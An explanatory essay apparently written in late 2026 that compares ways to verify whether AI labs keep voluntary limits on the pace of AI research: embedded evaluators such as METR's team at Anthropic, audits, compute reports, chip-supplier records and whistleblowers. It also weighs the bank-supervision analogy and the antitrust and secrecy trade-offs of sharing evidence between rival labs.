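In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's proposed waiting period but would also bar a lab from using a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Rivals could then test every model that labs were legally using for this purpose. But a lab would have a reason to release each model sooner to start the 90 days, even if the model needed more safety work. Somebody would also still have to check that the lab was not using an unreleased model.

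### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Who learns the result | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Unreleased models, training plans and how staff use AI | Work the lab keeps from them | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | Evaluators within days; the public may wait months |
| **Outside audits** | Whether a lab followed its written rules | Weak rules, and changes between audits | Usually the lab's board, sometimes a regulator | Often once a year |
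| **Reports of computing use** | The size of training runs and the share of chips used for research | False labels and gains from better methods | Whoever receives the reports, usually a regulator | Monthly or quarterly |
| **Chip and cloud suppliers' records** | How many chips a lab has bought or rented | Most of what the chips are doing | The supplier, and officials if the law requires it | Daily, in principle |
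| **Whistleblowers** | Deliberate cheating | Anything staff don't notice or are afraid to report | Officials, journalists or the public | Unpredictable |

Audits work well for rules that change slowly, such as a requirement to have a safety team, but poorly for a speed limit, because a lab could break the limit and gain several months before the next yearly audit. The results of the White House Accord's audits also go to each company's own board, not to its rivals.

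Reports of computing use could arrive sooner. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making developers report their largest training runs every quarter, but the usual gap between leading labs is also about three months. If a rule limits capability research to 5 percent of a lab's chips, the lab might also mislabel some of that research as safety work or customer service.

Suppliers' records can expose cruder cheating, such as underreporting chips. Suppose a lab reports having 900,000 chips, which entitles it to use 45,000 for capability research, but suppliers have provided a million. Using the 100,000 unreported chips for capability research could more than triple the number devoted to it. An inspector who compared the two totals would know to ask where the missing chips were, even without knowing what they were used for.

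Cloud records are most useful for checking labs that rent their chips. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centers, so its records would come largely from Google itself. Google and SpaceX both supply computing power to Anthropic, so these two rivals already know something about how much it uses, while Anthropic has no similar view of their use.

Staff can reveal what a lab hides from everyone else. A researcher would probably notice if managers told the team to relabel its experiments. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It might not protect someone who reported a broken private promise to slow down but could not point to any danger. Congress could protect reports about the pace of research and offer whistleblowers a share of any fine, as it already does for people who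 report securities fraud.

Whistleblowers also risk their careers and sometimes a great deal of money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. But at a lab whose staff hold millions of dollars in shares, reporting a breach could still cost an employee's friends and colleagues large sums.

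None of these methods is enough alone. Suppliers' records can show that chips are missing from a lab's reports, an embedded evaluator can find out what the reported chips are used for, and an employee can reveal work the lab has hidden from the evaluator.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

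The next month, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company.

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic itself decides what falls into them.

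These terms improve on an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication of a review or redact any part of it. METR staff had reviewed another part of the company's August risk report under that arrangement, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic did neither. But a rival has less reason to believe a favorable review if the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one.

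In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests METR is willing to disagree with the company publicly. But the review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerned. In the two-lab example, a lab that broke the agreement on July 15 would have gained about eight weeks by then.

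Other labs have accepted less, at least in public. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. Every signatory of the Accord has agreed to hire an external auditor, but that auditor may have much less access than an embedded evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR, whose list of partners in this work does not include xAI. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but testing one model doesn't show what a lab is doing with the next one.

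### The comparison with bank supervisors

Karpf points out that embedded evaluators, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, have no law or fines behind them. American bank regulators can demand records, order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, and remove its executives. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot force Anthropic to act.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

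METR is funded by donations and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This makes it less dependent on the labs it evaluates than an auditor paid by them would be, though it still relies on them for access and free use of their models.

A law could give evaluators much of what bank supervisors have, by guaranteeing their access, making it a crime to mislead them, and requiring a regulator to act on what they find. It could also address Karpf's worry that badly paid evaluators will hope for jobs at the lab, for example by imposing a waiting period. Senior bank examiners generally must wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they supervised. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

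Legal power is not enough if officials hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. A speed limit would need a quicker response, such as an automatic order to stop using a model for research until the lab explains a suspected breach.

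The law would also reduce how much rival labs need to know about each other's compliance. Banks can tolerate never seeing each other's confidential supervisory ratings because the government enforces the rules. Under a voluntary pact, the main enforcers are the other labs, which can respond to cheating by speeding up. The labs themselves therefore need to know when one of them has cheated.

### Reassuring rivals without teaching them

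Evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

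This concern is reasonable because publishing a faster training method could speed up the whole industry. But Anthropic also says it keeps some information private for commercial reasons, and gives information about computing and training as examples. Outsiders would need that information to check most of the proposed speed limits.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says labs learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Publication also lets outside scientists judge the quality of the evaluators' work. She thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify.

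Giving evaluators more secrets also creates a security risk. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to the accounts it uses for public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that held the secrets of five labs would be a much more attractive target.

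Sharing information through an evaluator doesn't remove the antitrust problem either. Figures on computing use and training dates can reveal when a product will arrive, and courts can find an illegal agreement even if competitors exchange such information through a third party. Federal antitrust agencies used to tell health care providers that they would ordinarily not challenge surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023.

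Similar conditions would work poorly for AI labs. There are only about five main labs, so one could easily account for more than a quarter of the total. A three-month delay would also let a cheating lab in the two-lab example gain six weeks before its rival saw any evidence.

Congress could require each lab to report to a regulator, which would publish only whether the lab had complied. The labs would not have to exchange data or make agreements with each other. But they would have to trust the regulator, and an administration that wanted faster development might prefer not to announce a breach.

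Without a law, an evaluator could certify narrow statements. For example, it might confirm that a lab had used no more than 5 percent of its computing power for capability research in November, or that no model less than 90 days old had worked on its successor. Rivals would learn whether the lab had stayed within its limits but not how it trained its models. Each lab could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing its own certificate without promising its rivals anything.

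Cotra's case for openness is strongest when an evaluator has to judge whether a model is safe, because experts disagree about what the evidence means and need to see it. Counting chips or checking dates requires less judgment, so rivals could accept more secrecy if they trusted that the inspector was honest and had enough access.
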